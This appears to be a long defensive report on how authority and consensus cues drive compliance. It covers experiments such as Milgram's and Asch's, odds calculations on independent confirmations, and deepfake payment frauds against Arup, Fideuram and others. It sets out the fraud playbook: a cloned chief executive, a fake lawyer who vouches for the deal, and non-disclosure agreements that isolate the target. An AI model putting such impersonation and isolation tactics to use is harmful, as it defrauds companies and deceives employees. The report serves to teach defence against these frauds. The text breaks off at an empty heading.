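# Authority and social proof in AI-driven persuasion: how the cues work, how they are faked, and which defences reduce compliance

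## Why people defer to authority and to agreement, and how AI can fake both

Authority and social proof are two of the cues people use to decide whether to do what someone asks. An authority cue, such as a title, a uniform, or a known voice or face, suggests that a request comes from someone entitled to make it or expert in the matter. Social proof, also called a consensus cue, is a sign that other people already believe or do something, which the observer treats as a reason to do the same. Swindlers have long imitated both, and artificial intelligence has made this easier. One operator can now copy a chief executive's voice or fake a group of colleagues who seem to agree.

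The practical setting is social engineering, which means deceiving people, instead of breaking into systems, to obtain money, access or information. Phishing does this by written message and vishing by voice call. Either can now include a deepfake, AI-generated audio, image or video that imitates a real person. The engineering firm Arup lost $25 million after a finance employee joined a video call. A security manager quoted in *Deepfake attacks surge as criminals target trust, not systems* (Mashabane, 2026) said nobody else on the call was real.

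### Two shortcuts that usually work

The usual starting point is *Influence*, Cialdini's book on why people say yes. Cialdini, a social psychologist, combined laboratory experiments with nearly three years among salespeople, fund-raisers and advertisers, often undercover. His principle of social proof is that people work out what is correct partly by finding out what others think is correct. He considers this a sound habit because people generally make fewer mistakes when they follow social evidence than when they act against it.

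Problems arise when people respond to signs of authority or agreement alone. Cialdini's example is canned laughter on television. Everyone he asked disliked it, and anyone can tell it is fake, yet in experiments it made audiences laugh longer and more often. So recognising a fake does not always cancel its effect, although laughing at a bad joke, unlike wiring money, costs nothing.

Deference to authority has a similar history. Parents and teachers knew more than the child did and controlled the rewards and punishments, so the child benefited from obeying them. Employers and judges later take their place. Cialdini argues that here too people often react to symbols without checking for the substance, and he names three kinds: titles, clothes, and trappings such as an expensive car. People can claim a title without doing the years of work needed to earn it. An American coffee brand sold a lot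 of decaffeinated coffee using an actor who warned viewers about caffeine. He had no medical credentials but had played a doctor on television.

Cialdini and Goldstein (2004), in *Social Influence*, distinguish authority based on expertise from authority based on rank in a hierarchy. A fraudster can fake expertise by posing as a lawyer, fake rank by posing as a chief executive, or use both in the same fraud. Cialdini and Goldstein also point out that most organisations would stop working efficiently if deference were not the norm, so telling people to obey less is not much of a defence.

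Inside an organisation, people have had good reason to rely on both shortcuts. An impostor posing as the finance director had to look and sound like her, and know what she knew, in front of people who had met her. Colleagues who approved of a payment had normally each looked at it, or at least could have. Nobody needed to think about these conditions because they were hard to fake.

People are also poor judges of how far they rely on such shortcuts. CREST, a British centre for security research, published an account of experiments in which strangers tried to talk employees into unsafe acts. In a survey of academic researchers in the Netherlands, nobody expected to install software if an unknown caller asked them to, and 3% expected to hand a stranger their office key. In the experiments, 40% of employees who had received no training installed the software and 59% handed over the key. The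 comparison is loose because the survey and the experiments covered different people, but the gap is very large.

### Going along and being convinced

People follow a group for two reasons, and Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, gave them the names still in use. Normative influence is "an influence to conform with the positive expectations of another", which leads someone to go along to be accepted or to avoid friction. Informational influence is the pull to accept what others say "as evidence about reality". The two usually occur together, but either can occur alone. A junior accountant may agree to a payment in a meeting while privately thinking it looks wrong. She may also believe a colleague she dislikes because he saw what happened.

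To separate the two, Deutsch and Gerard adapted an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which a subject picks which of three lines matches a given line after hearing several apparent fellow subjects give the same plainly wrong answer. In one version, students sat face to face with three people secretly working with the experimenters. In another, partitions hid the students from one another, and they answered by pressing a button and saw the others' answers as lamps lit on a panel. A further version kept the partitions and lamps, but the students were told that they were in a group competing for theatre tickets and that every individual mistake counted against the group.

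The others answered wrongly on 24 trials. Students who sat face to face with the stooges went along 7.1 times on average, and students behind partitions 5.9 times. Students behind partitions who also had a shared prize to win went along 12.5 times. The prize gave nobody any new information about the lines, so normative influence explains the doubling. Asch's control subjects, judging alone, had averaged fewer than one error, so the 5.9 errors behind partitions suggest a good deal of informational influence. But many students had not grasped that their answers were anonymous, so social pressure probably caused some of those errors. Each of these conditions had only 13 to 15 students, so the averages are rough.

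The three "people" behind the lamps were really one hidden accomplice working a set of switches. This was an early synthetic group, in which one operator or AI system controls the words of several apparent people or agents.

Students also went along with the group more often when they judged the lines from memory and so had less evidence of their own. An employee who hears for the first time about a secret acquisition similarly has little evidence to set against the claim. Students behind partitions who wrote down their own answer before seeing the others' made an average of 1.4 errors, compared with 5.9 for those who did not. Those who wrote it on an erasable pad that nobody else would see averaged 3.9 errors, so part of the protection came from believing that someone might check.

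### Why it matters whether the voices are independent

Taking agreement as evidence makes sense only under a condition called source independence: the degree to which several voices reached their view separately, so that each adds evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes it possible to put numbers on this. It is easiest to use with odds:

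*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose an employee is asked to pay an unfamiliar supplier, and 20% of such requests are genuine. The odds that this one is genuine are 1 to 4, or 0.25. She asks her colleagues, each of whom confirms 90% of genuine requests and 10% of false ones, so a confirmation is nine times likelier if the request is genuine. One confirmation raises the odds to 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, a probability of 2.25 ÷ 3.25, or about 69%. If three colleagues check separately and all confirm, the odds are multiplied by 9 × 9 × 9 = 729, which raises them to about 182 to 1, a probability of about 99%.

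If the second and third colleagues always repeat the first, they will say yes once the first has, whether or not the request is genuine. Their confirmations therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1. Only the first confirmation is evidence, so the chance that the request is genuine stays at 69%.

If a forger can produce confirmations at will, even the first one provides no evidence that a request is genuine. False requests then arrive with confirmations as often as genuine ones do, so every ratio is 1 and the chance stays at the initial 20%.

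Real cases fall in between. Colleagues may copy whoever speaks first half the time and check for themselves otherwise. Or a forger may be behind only some of the false requests, say one in ten, and fake confirmations for those as often as genuine requests receive real ones.

| Source of the three confirmations | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance that the request is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Three colleagues who each checked | 729 | 99% |
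| One who checked, two who copy half the time | about 27 | 87% |
| Three colleagues who each checked, but a forger is behind one false request in ten | about 10 | 71% |
| One who checked, two who always repeat | 9 | 69% |
| A forger behind every false request | 1 | 20% |

The one-in-ten case is worrying because even fairly rare forgery lowers the chance after three confirmations from near-certainty to 71%. More confirmations barely help. Thirty would also leave the chance at about 71%, because forgery at this rate keeps the combined ratio from ever rising above 10.

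Philosophers disagree about how far this reasoning extends. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, rejects the principle that an opinion which merely follows another never adds weight, and argues that the formal case for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. The principle is open to doubt for real people, because someone who chose carefully whom to follow gives an outsider some evidence that the leader is reliable. This objection does not apply to a persona in a synthetic group, which chose nobody.

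The same reasoning applies to authority cues. The finance director's voice on the telephone was strong evidence of who was calling when hardly anyone could imitate it. As imitation gets easier, the likelihood ratio of a familiar voice falls towards 1, however convincing the voice sounds.

### What AI changes

Most obviously, generative AI makes fake personas cheaper to run, because a campaign no longer needs staff to write for them. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) illustrate the limits of relying on human writers with the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016: 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI to lift the limits on cost and pace, but the Russian example is also a reason not to assume that more output means more persuasion.

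Cheaper personas can also be more numerous. Schroeder and colleagues project that a single adversary could run thousands of them using AI agents, which are AI systems that hold conversations or take actions towards a goal over several steps. Each persona could keep its own identity and memory, and vary its tone while serving a shared aim. Software and attentive readers used to spot copied messages by their identical wording, but a group that varies its wording looks independent even when it isn't. Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* that it is trivial to base several agents on one source of data, so the number of agents that hold an opinion has no bearing on whether it is right.

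AI can also imitate particular people the target knows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that deepfakes are becoming more realistic and harder to identify, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*. Considering the same report's implications for corporate crime, the law firm Hogan Lovells concluded that it has never been easier to defraud a company or harder to check whether something is real.

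Finally, AI can keep up a fake identity in conversation. Older networks of automated accounts broadcast slogans. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the risks for Africa, describes a plausible scenario in which AI personas hold long conversations, respond to criticism and build up credibility over time. Asking a follow-up question used to be an easy way to test a forged letter, because the letter could not answer. That test is much weaker against a system that replies at once and in character.

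### What AI leaves as it was

People used authority and agreement as shortcuts before AI, and the reasons for doing so still hold. Most requests that appear to come from a manager really do. An attacker still needs someone to act on the request and a bank account to receive the money.

People still do some of the work in these schemes. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* forecasts that campaigns mixing people and AI are more likely than fully autonomous ones, because effective operations still depend on local networks. The forecast is about politics, but a recent fraud case fits it. Woollacott (2026), in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*, reports US charges against three people who allegedly used AI to imitate executives and lawyers. According to the charges, one defendant played most of the lawyers himself and kept a handwritten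 script for the calls.

That script was meant to persuade victims not to discuss the matter with fellow employees. If the allegation is right, the fraudsters understood the value of independent sources. On the figures used above, forged confirmations leave the chance that a request is genuine at 20%, but if one real colleague looks into it and declines to confirm it, the chance falls below 3%. Checking with a person the attacker does not control is still as useful as it was before AI, provided the employee can reach that person and knows they are real.

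### The defender's questions

Someone who has to protect an organisation, or judge whether it is protected, needs answers to roughly the following, in this order:

1. How do actual frauds stage several people at once?
2. How far does an authority cue raise the compliance rate, the share of targeted people who do what the request asks?
3. How far does apparent agreement change judgement, and do people discount voices that are not independent?
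4. Does agreement still exert pressure when the group openly consists of AI agents?
5. How do people respond to AI-written messages and cloned voices?
6. How can an organisation measure its own susceptibility, given that asking staff to predict their behaviour works so badly?
7. Does training reduce that susceptibility, and for how long?
8. Which procedures and identity checks prevent a loss even after an employee has believed the lie?
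9. What changes when the recipient of the request is itself an AI agent?

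## How frauds stage several people at once

A fraudster who poses only as a chief executive gives the target a single person to doubt. Several of the best-known recent frauds added other characters, such as colleagues on a video call or an outside lawyer already working on the deal. One character gave the order, and another made it look as if somebody else had checked the matter and was satisfied. In most cases, one of them also gave the target a reason not to ask anyone outside the group.

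### Arup: a meeting made of recordings

In January 2024 an employee in the finance department of Arup's Hong Kong office received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. It described a secret transaction, and the employee suspected phishing. CNN, citing a police briefing that February, reported that the employee put these doubts aside after joining a video call on which the other people looked and sounded like colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$26 million) to five local bank accounts.

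Baron Chan, a senior Hong Kong police officer, told reporters that the fraudsters in this case had found video and audio of the executives on YouTube and used deepfake technology to imitate their voices. According to the news site HKFP, he added that the videos were pre-recorded and involved no dialogue with the victim. His account doesn't support the common view that this case proves criminals can hold a live conversation behind several false faces. The South China Morning Post reported that the fraudsters asked the employee for a self-introduction, that the figures on screen mainly gave orders, and that the meeting then ended abruptly. Afterwards the fraudsters kept in touch by message, email and one-to-one video calls. Chan's remark about recordings seems to concern only the group meeting, so it is unclear how the later calls worked.

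Recordings were probably enough because a junior employee in a meeting with senior people expects to listen, and nobody finds it odd when most of those present say nothing. By attending, the silent colleagues appeared to know about the transaction and to have no objection to it. An employee who doubts a secret request would naturally want to ask a colleague. The call seemed to provide several, so it replaced the check that might have exposed the fraud.

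Asking any of the faces an unexpected question might also have done so in that meeting, but it would be a weaker test of an AI system that can reply.

The employee discovered the fraud after checking with head office. Police received a report on 29 January, after all the money had gone. The 15 transfers averaged more than HK$13 million each, and somebody else at the company or its bank could have asked what any of them was for. The public accounts do not record whether anyone did.

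### The $129 million indictment: a lawyer who already knows

The fullest description of a staged group comes from the US criminal case mentioned earlier. On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against three men, which the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the current administration's name for AI. Police in Spain and Britain had arrested the men between June and September, and extradition requests are pending. The allegations have not yet been tested at trial.

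Prosecutors say the group operated between July 2024 and February 2026, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026), and took more than $129 million. Its usual targets were accounting staff with the power to approve large payments. The alleged method had four steps:

1. The employee received an email in the chief executive's name, asking for help with a confidential transaction.
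2. The group arranged a phone or video call, using AI to imitate the chief executive's voice and sometimes face.
3. The supposed chief executive sent the employee to a lawyer at a large international firm, who was said to be working on the same deal. A member of the group played the lawyer.
4. The lawyer eventually told the employee to wire the money, and where to send it.

Staff with any fraud training know to be wary of a chief executive who suddenly demands a transfer. In this case, the chief executive asked only for help, and the payment instruction came last, from the lawyer. By the time anyone mentioned a bank account, the employee had already agreed to take part and had dealt with two people who seemed to know each other's business.

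The lawyer also added the authority of expertise to the chief executive's authority of rank, and because he came from outside the company, he could seem to have no stake in the boss's wishes. *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) draws on the indictment to argue that a lawyer who already knows about a deal can sound like someone vouching for it independently. Using the figures from the earlier supplier example, an employee who counted the two men as separate checkers would put the chance that the request was genuine at about 95%. The chance would still be 20%, because one operation can forge both confirmations at will.

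If the allegations are right, this design is effective because contacting the lawyer feels like checking. The employee takes the initiative and speaks to a professional. According to the indictment as Brinsa describes it, the group generally borrowed the names of actual lawyers, often at one of the 50 largest firms in the world. An employee who searched for the name would therefore find a real person at a real firm, but would not learn whether that person was the one on the telephone. Because the people making the request supplied the contact, this check would not count as call-back verification, which means confirming a request through contact details held beforehand.

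### The reason not to ask anyone else

Both characters in the alleged scheme also tried to keep the employee away from real colleagues. In one attempt, the first email arrived through an electronic signature service with a non-disclosure agreement attached. Once the employee signed it, discussing the matter with a colleague would seem to breach a legal duty.

The lawyer then explained the duty of secrecy. The handwritten script found by prosecutors justified it on the grounds that the company to be acquired was publicly listed, and mentioned insider trading. The explanation is plausible because acquisitions of listed companies do require secrecy, and an employee who talks about one can cause serious trouble. The most careful employees may be the most likely to comply.

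According to Brinsa, the script also included an answer for an employee who asked whether any colleague had signed the same agreement. The lawyer was to say no and add that the chief executive had expected the question. The employee would then believe that there was no colleague to consult and that the chief executive had foreseen the doubt and did not share it, so asking around would have felt like going behind his back.

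Fraudsters also need to keep the employee from talking to real colleagues, and this isolation matters as much as the false confirmations do. As the earlier example showed, one colleague who says she has never heard of the deal can count for more than any number of forged confirmations. She also gives the employee an ally in doubting it, and experiments on conformity have found that a single ally does a lot to weaken a group's influence.

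### Two banks, one month apart

On 8 October 2024 an employee at a New York investment bank received the email with the non-disclosure agreement. Edelson (2026) reported in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* that the employee authorised a $2.85 million transfer, but the operations department stopped it. Brinsa, working from the indictment, gives the same sum and credits the back office, which processes approved payments, with stopping the transfer.

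About a month later, prosecutors say, a bank in Rhode Island lost $2,684,580 to the same routine. The sums were similar and, if the allegations are right, the deception worked at both banks, but in New York someone who had not been on the calls was able to hold the payment.

According to Brinsa, the indictment mentions the back office in half a sentence and does not explain why it stepped in. The staff may have followed a rule requiring a second approval (dual authorisation), or somebody may simply have noticed an odd account number. There is no public description of the Rhode Island bank's controls either. Still, the New York case shows that a fraud can completely deceive an employee without causing a loss.

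The totals give a rough idea of how often the scheme worked. The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) that the group targeted thousands of companies. Prosecutors itemised the losses of six companies, ranging from the Rhode Island bank's $2.7 million to a British financial technology company's $11.6 million. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) added these up to about $31.9 million, an average of roughly $5.3 million each. If the other victims lost similar amounts, about 24 companies would account for the whole $129 million. With thousands of targets, that would be a success rate of around 1% or less.

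This estimate is shaky because the six named losses may be unusually large, and "targeted" may mean only one unanswered email. Still, it suggests that most approaches failed but the scheme was very profitable. A company that has turned away several such attempts has learned little about whether it would withstand the next one.

It is also unclear how much AI contributed. Prosecutors have not named the tools or explained how the imitation worked. A cloned voice helps a fraud most when the target knows the real one, as an employee may know the chief executive's. Few people in an accounts department have heard a particular partner at a foreign law firm speak, so a confident man with a script could play that part without a cloned voice.

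### Fideuram: when the target is the chairman

Fideuram, a private bank owned by the Italian group Intesa Sanpaolo, sent about €95 million abroad in February 2026 after a fraud aimed at its chairman. The Italian press reported it in September. The chairman received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. According to Avico (2026), in *Truffa da 36 milioni all'ex presidente di Fideuram*, citing the newspaper Corriere della Sera, the message requested urgent transfers through Fideuram's treasury so that Intesa would not miss a financial opportunity abroad. It claimed that the money had to come from Fideuram because practical obstacles prevented Intesa from making the transfers alone.

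The second character was again a lawyer. Il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) reported that the fraudsters used AI to recreate the voice of a well-known business lawyer. They gave the order in writing and the reassurance by voice, whereas the group in the American case allegedly used AI to imitate the chief executive's voice as well. They may have put the order in a text message because a bank's chairman presumably speaks to the head of the parent group often enough to notice a slightly wrong manner, which is harder to detect in writing.

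Most of the transfers went to China and Hong Kong, according to Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026). Banks worked together to recover part of the money, but at least €36 million, by then converted into cryptocurrency, was still missing in September. Headlines gave such different figures for the fraud because the amount stolen was much larger than the amount still missing. At most about €59 million was recovered, which is a large share for such cases, but victims can't count on recovering that much.

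Fideuram's chairman had decades of standing and could presumably have telephoned Messina himself, whereas most advice about this kind of fraud is meant for junior employees who are afraid to question a senior one. His seniority may even have made things worse. If he passed the request on in the ordinary way, the treasury staff received a genuine instruction from their chairman. A fake-voice detector would not have helped them, and calling the chairman back would have confirmed the order. Someone had to check with Messina, in whose name the request was first made. Press accounts do not describe what controls applied between the chairman and the treasury, or how far secrecy kept him from consulting others.

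### Staged email threads before generative AI

Staging several people at once does not require AI. In September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the email security company Proofpoint described how a group it calls TA453 had begun using several personas in a single email thread. Proofpoint considers TA453 aligned with the Iranian state. The group's targets included academics and specialists on the Middle East, and it wanted information rather than money.

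In one thread, the attackers posed as a research director at an American foreign-policy institute and copied in a second persona, supposedly a researcher at the Pew Research Center. A day later they replied to everyone as the second persona, apparently to make the exchange look real and prompt an answer. In another thread, they used three personas to target someone working on genome research. Once the target had replied, they used the first persona to send a link to a malicious document.

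Proofpoint explained the technique as social proof. The copied-in expert's presence on the thread suggested that a respected person already thought the conversation worth having (informational influence), and his reply made it a little awkward for the target to stay silent (normative influence). He gave no orders and made no arguments. Nobody has measured how much either kind of group influence added.

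TA453 does not seem to have tried to isolate its targets. It had less need to, because a scholar asked about her own field has no particular reason to consult anyone before replying. She could have noticed that the personas claimed to work for well-known institutions but wrote from personal accounts with providers such as Gmail and Outlook. A better-equipped attacker can avoid this flaw by breaking into a real account.

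Proofpoint also noted that the method takes more resources per target, because the operator has to coordinate several characters and risks exposing all of them at once. Generative AI is more likely to weaken this limit than any other.

### Ferrari and WPP: two attempts that failed

In July 2024 an executive at the carmaker Ferrari received WhatsApp messages from an unfamiliar number that appeared to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. Bloomberg reported that the messages concerned a large acquisition, told the executive to expect a non-disclosure agreement from a lawyer, and claimed that Italy's market regulator and the Milan stock exchange already knew about the deal. This kind of consensus cue takes the least effort to fake, because merely mentioning serious institutions was enough to suggest that they had accepted the acquisition as real.

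A phone call followed, in a good imitation of Vigna's southern Italian accent. The executive noticed something slightly mechanical in the intonation and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended to him a few days before, and the caller hung up.

That question worked because the answer was not public and had not come from the caller. It tested whether the speaker was Vigna, whereas listening harder would have tested only how good the imitation was. But the executive had to think of the question under pressure, and it relied on a recent private memory that he and his chief executive shared, which an accounts clerk in a foreign subsidiary usually would not have.

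The attempted fraud against the advertising group WPP, which the Guardian reported in May 2024, was more like the Arup case. Fraudsters set up a WhatsApp account with a public photograph of the chief executive, Mark Read, and used it to arrange a Microsoft Teams meeting with the head of one of the group's agencies. In the meeting, they impersonated another senior executive with a cloned voice and YouTube footage, and posed as Read off camera in the chat window. They asked the agency head to set up a new business, aiming to get money and personal details.

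WPP credited the vigilance of its staff, including the executive concerned, but did not say what gave the fraud away. Afterwards, Read warned colleagues to be suspicious of any secret transaction or payment that nobody else knew about. This is better advice than asking people to look for flaws in a video, because the demand for secrecy is part of how the fraud works and will remain when fake videos no longer have visible flaws. But a company that makes real acquisitions cannot treat every confidential request as false, so the warning is useful only if employees know whom they are always allowed to tell about such a request.

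### What the known cases leave out

These cases are a selected sample, because companies rarely announce that they have lost money this way. Police in Hong Kong withheld Arup's name, and the company confirmed it was the victim only in May 2024. Seven months passed between the Fideuram transfers and the press reports. Large losses and failed attempts that make the target look good reach the news, but small losses and approaches that everyone ignored mostly do not. The cases therefore show what a staged group can do, but they can't be used to calculate a compliance rate. They also can't establish that several impostors succeed more often than one, because nobody has recorded comparable frauds in which a lone impostor made the same request.

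As far as the public record shows, people ran the frauds against companies and used AI mainly to imitate voices and faces. No account describes AI agents choosing the targets or playing every role by themselves. The cases are therefore evidence of the methods such agents might use, but only weak evidence of how well the agents would use them.

The table's last column shows where someone stopped the fraud or, if nobody did, an outside check that could have stopped it. The entries for the two American banks rest on unproven allegations.

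| Case | Authority cue | Consensus cue | Isolation device | Where it stopped, or could have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arup, 2024 | Message and video of the chief financial officer | Several familiar colleagues on the call | A "secret" transaction | Could have: a call to head office before the first of 15 transfers |
| New York investment bank, 2024 | Email in the chief executive's name | Outside lawyer who already knew of the deal | Non-disclosure agreement | Did: the back office held the payment after the employee had authorised it |
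| Rhode Island bank, 2024 | Fake chief executive, under the same alleged routine | Fake outside lawyer | Demand for confidentiality | Could have: a second person confirming the deal and the account independently |
| Fideuram, 2026 | WhatsApp message from the parent group's chief executive | Cloned voice of a well-known lawyer | Not clear from press accounts; urgency left less time to consult | Could have: a call to the parent's chief executive on a known number |
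| TA453 emails, 2022 | Names and posts of real experts | Other experts copied in, one of whom replied | None reported | Could have: a message to the expert's institutional address |
| Ferrari, 2024 | Messages and cloned voice of the chief executive | Claim that a regulator and the stock exchange already knew | Secrecy and a promised non-disclosure agreement | Did: a question that only the real chief executive could answer |
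| WPP, 2024 | Photograph and chat messages of the chief executive | A second senior executive in the meeting | Not reported in detail; the later staff warning mentioned secret deals | Did: the targeted executive and colleagues, by means not made public |

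## How far authority cues raise compliance

Compliance rates cannot be calculated from known frauds, because most failed attempts go unrecorded, but they can be measured in experiments, where researchers count everyone they approach. Even then, a high rate does not show that authority caused the compliance, since many people will open an invoice or give a stranger a coin whoever asks. Measuring an authority cue's effect requires making the same request with and without the cue, and some of the most famous studies did not make that comparison.

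### Milgram's experiments

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, ran the best-known experiments on obedience in 1961 and 1962. He recruited members of the public for what he called a study of memory. Each volunteer acted as "teacher" and had to give another man, the "learner", an electric shock for every mistake, raising the voltage one switch at a time to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. In the standard version he cried out from the next room and later fell silent. If the volunteer hesitated, an experimenter in the same room urged him on with four set phrases.

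In one version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, 25 of 40 volunteers obeyed the experimenter's instructions to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, up to the maximum of 450 volts. Psychiatrists who read a description of the experiment expected roughly one in a thousand to do so.

Textbooks usually quote that result, but Milgram ran 23 versions. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled the 21 in which going to 450 volts meant obeying the experimenter. Across these, 323 of 740 people (44%) did so. The versions that matter most to an organisation varied who gave the instructions and who else was there:

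| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Standard | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Volunteer reads out the words while someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Two fellow teachers press the volunteer to obey | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| Experimenter leaves and puts a fellow teacher in charge | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
| Experimenter leaves a telephone number | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
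| Experimenter leaves and a fellow teacher merely suggests the shock levels | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Two experimenters give opposite instructions | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Volunteer chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

The version of Milgram's experiment in which volunteers chose the shock level themselves is the closest thing to a control. Only one of them went to 450 volts, so the experimenter's instructions raised the share who did by about 60 percentage points.

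These rates are rough. With 40 people, a result of 62.5% is compatible with a true rate between about 47% and 76%. When Milgram repeated one version, changing only the actors, the number who went to the end fell from 26 of 40 to 20, so a gap of 15 points between two versions may mean very little. After he moved the experiment from Yale to a dingy office in Bridgeport, 19 of 40 obeyed, and Haslam and colleagues found no reliable effect of the setting. Explicit instruction seems to have mattered much more than the prestige of the location.

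When two peers refused, obedience fell by more than 50 percentage points. When two peers urged the volunteer on, it rose by only 10, an increase that Haslam and colleagues could barely distinguish from chance. If fraud works the same way, keeping real dissenters away from the target would help the fraudster more than adding fake supporters.

A fellow teacher had much more influence when the experimenter put him in charge. The comparison is weak because each version had only 20 people and the man in charge also gave firmer directions. Still, the alleged $129 million fraud used a similar arrangement, in which the supposed chief executive handed the employee over to a lawyer.

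Almost everyone carried on when somebody else pressed the switch, the highest rate in the table. Splitting a task between people can therefore be risky. An employee who only prepares a payment, knowing that a colleague will release it, may feel just as little need to object.

### Repeating Milgram

Ethics committees no longer allow the full procedure. The psychologist Jerry Burger (2009) worked within this limit by screening out people likely to find it distressing and ending every session at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. He had to stop 28 of his 40 participants (70%) as they prepared to go on. In Milgram's comparable version, 82.5% went past that point, and 79% of those continued to the end. Elms (2009), Milgram's former research assistant, questioned how far Burger's study counted as a replication. The doubt is reasonable, because Burger's participants never had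 to decide whether to go on shocking a man who had stopped answering.

Burger also tested a peer who refused, and 19 of 30 participants (63%) were still willing to continue. Miller pointed out in *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram” (Burger, 2009)* that this drop was not statistically significant. The 63% is also far above Milgram's 10%, but the two tests differed. Milgram used two peers, one refusing at 150 volts and the other at 210, and then let the session run. Burger's single peer stopped at 90 volts, before the learner had demanded anything, and the session ended too early to show whether others might have followed later. Thirty people are also too few to reveal a moderate effect. For a workplace, the result suggests that one doubtful colleague may not be enough to reduce compliance, particularly if she objects before anything looks clearly wrong.

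Recent experiments have found no sign that obedience has declined since the 1960s. According to Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram's Experiment Today?*, a 2015 Polish replication found more obedience than Milgram had, although at lower shock levels. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, used the same shortened procedure in Poland. Thirty-six of the 40 participants who only tested the learner pressed all ten switches, compared with 31 of the 40 who had first taught him the material and so might have felt partly responsible for his mistakes. That difference could be due to chance, but the experimenter had to urge the teaching group on more often.

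### What Milgram's volunteers were doing

Critics have questioned whether Milgram measured obedience at all. His notes suggest that volunteers found some versions hard to take seriously, and anyone who thought the shocks were fake had little reason to stop. In his follow-up survey, about four in five said they had believed the learner was certainly or probably receiving shocks. These answers are weak evidence, though, because volunteers could excuse their behaviour by claiming to have seen through the trick. Haslam and colleagues accept that belief in the shocks may have varied between versions, which would make the comparisons in the table less reliable.

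Tape recordings also show that the experimenter often went well beyond his four scripted phrases. This makes the published procedure misleading, but it matters less to someone defending against fraud, because fraudsters also improvise.

The longest-running argument is about motive. Milgram thought that obedient people enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and stop feeling responsible. Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam argue instead for "engaged followership", in which volunteers continued because they identified with science and thought the experiment worthwhile. The experimenter's set phrases offer some support for this view. If people were simply following orders, the plainest order should have worked best, but the one outright order, that the volunteer had no choice, always led to refusal. Milder phrases, such as the statement that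 the experiment required the volunteer to continue, generally worked.

Grzyb and Dolinski reply that a polite request from a superior often amounts to a command. They add that the outright order broke the promise, made at the start, that volunteers could leave at any time. They also cite two findings against engaged followership. Experts judged that volunteers in one of the versions with the highest obedience would identify more with the learner than with the experimenter, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Obedience was also just as high when researchers presented the task as a commercial marketing test. These are better objections than their point about the volunteers' obvious stress, because people can believe in a cause and still find it stressful to serve.

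When Milgram asked volunteers to divide up the responsibility, the obedient ones assigned only slightly more to the experimenter than to themselves, which is a difficulty for his explanation. Grzyb and Dolinski suggest that guilt may have altered the volunteers' answers by the time he asked. That is possible, but it makes the explanation hard to test.

A simpler explanation is that people dread open confrontation. In the versions where volunteers could stop without defying the experimenter to his face, an average of 11% went to the end, compared with 55% in the versions where they could not. The versions also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of confrontation. But the explanation fits a familiar office problem, in which someone suspects a request is wrong and cannot find a polite way to refuse it.

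A fraudster can use both loyalty and awkwardness without knowing which one explains compliance. A story about a confidential acquisition appeals to an employee's loyalty to the company, and staying on the line makes it awkward to refuse.

### The guard's uniform

Bickman (1974), in *The Social Power of a Uniform*, tested small requests on people in the street who, unlike Milgram's volunteers, had not agreed to take part in an experiment. An experimenter dressed as a guard, a milkman or a civilian asked passers-by to pick up a paper bag, give a stranger a dime for a parking meter or move away from a bus stop. For the parking meter request, 33% complied with the civilian and 89% with the guard, according to Coglode's *We have a strong tendency to comply with those in charge*, which gives the sample as 153 pedestrians. The milkman did not do significantly better than the civilian, according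 to Save My Exams' *Situational Factors Research (OCR GCSE Psychology)*, so a uniform alone was not enough to raise compliance significantly.

The guard's uniform therefore raised compliance with the request for a coin by about 56 percentage points, although a guard has no more authority than a milkman over who pays for parking. In a second experiment, Bickman varied whether the guard could see if people obeyed, and found that this made no difference to compliance. He concluded that the guard's power probably came from seeming legitimate, since people who feared punishment should have obeyed less when he could not see them. However, college students who answered Bickman's questionnaires rated the guard as no more powerful or legitimate than the other two.

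In Milgram's laboratory, by contrast, obedience dropped sharply once the experimenter left. The difference is probably that handing over a dime takes a moment and hurts nobody, while Milgram's volunteers had to keep choosing to hurt someone, and many needed repeated urging. Payment frauds can resemble either situation. A single routine transfer is more like handing over the dime. The Arup fraud was more like Milgram's experiment, because the employee made 15 transfers and the fraudsters kept in touch after the group call.

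### The doctor on the telephone

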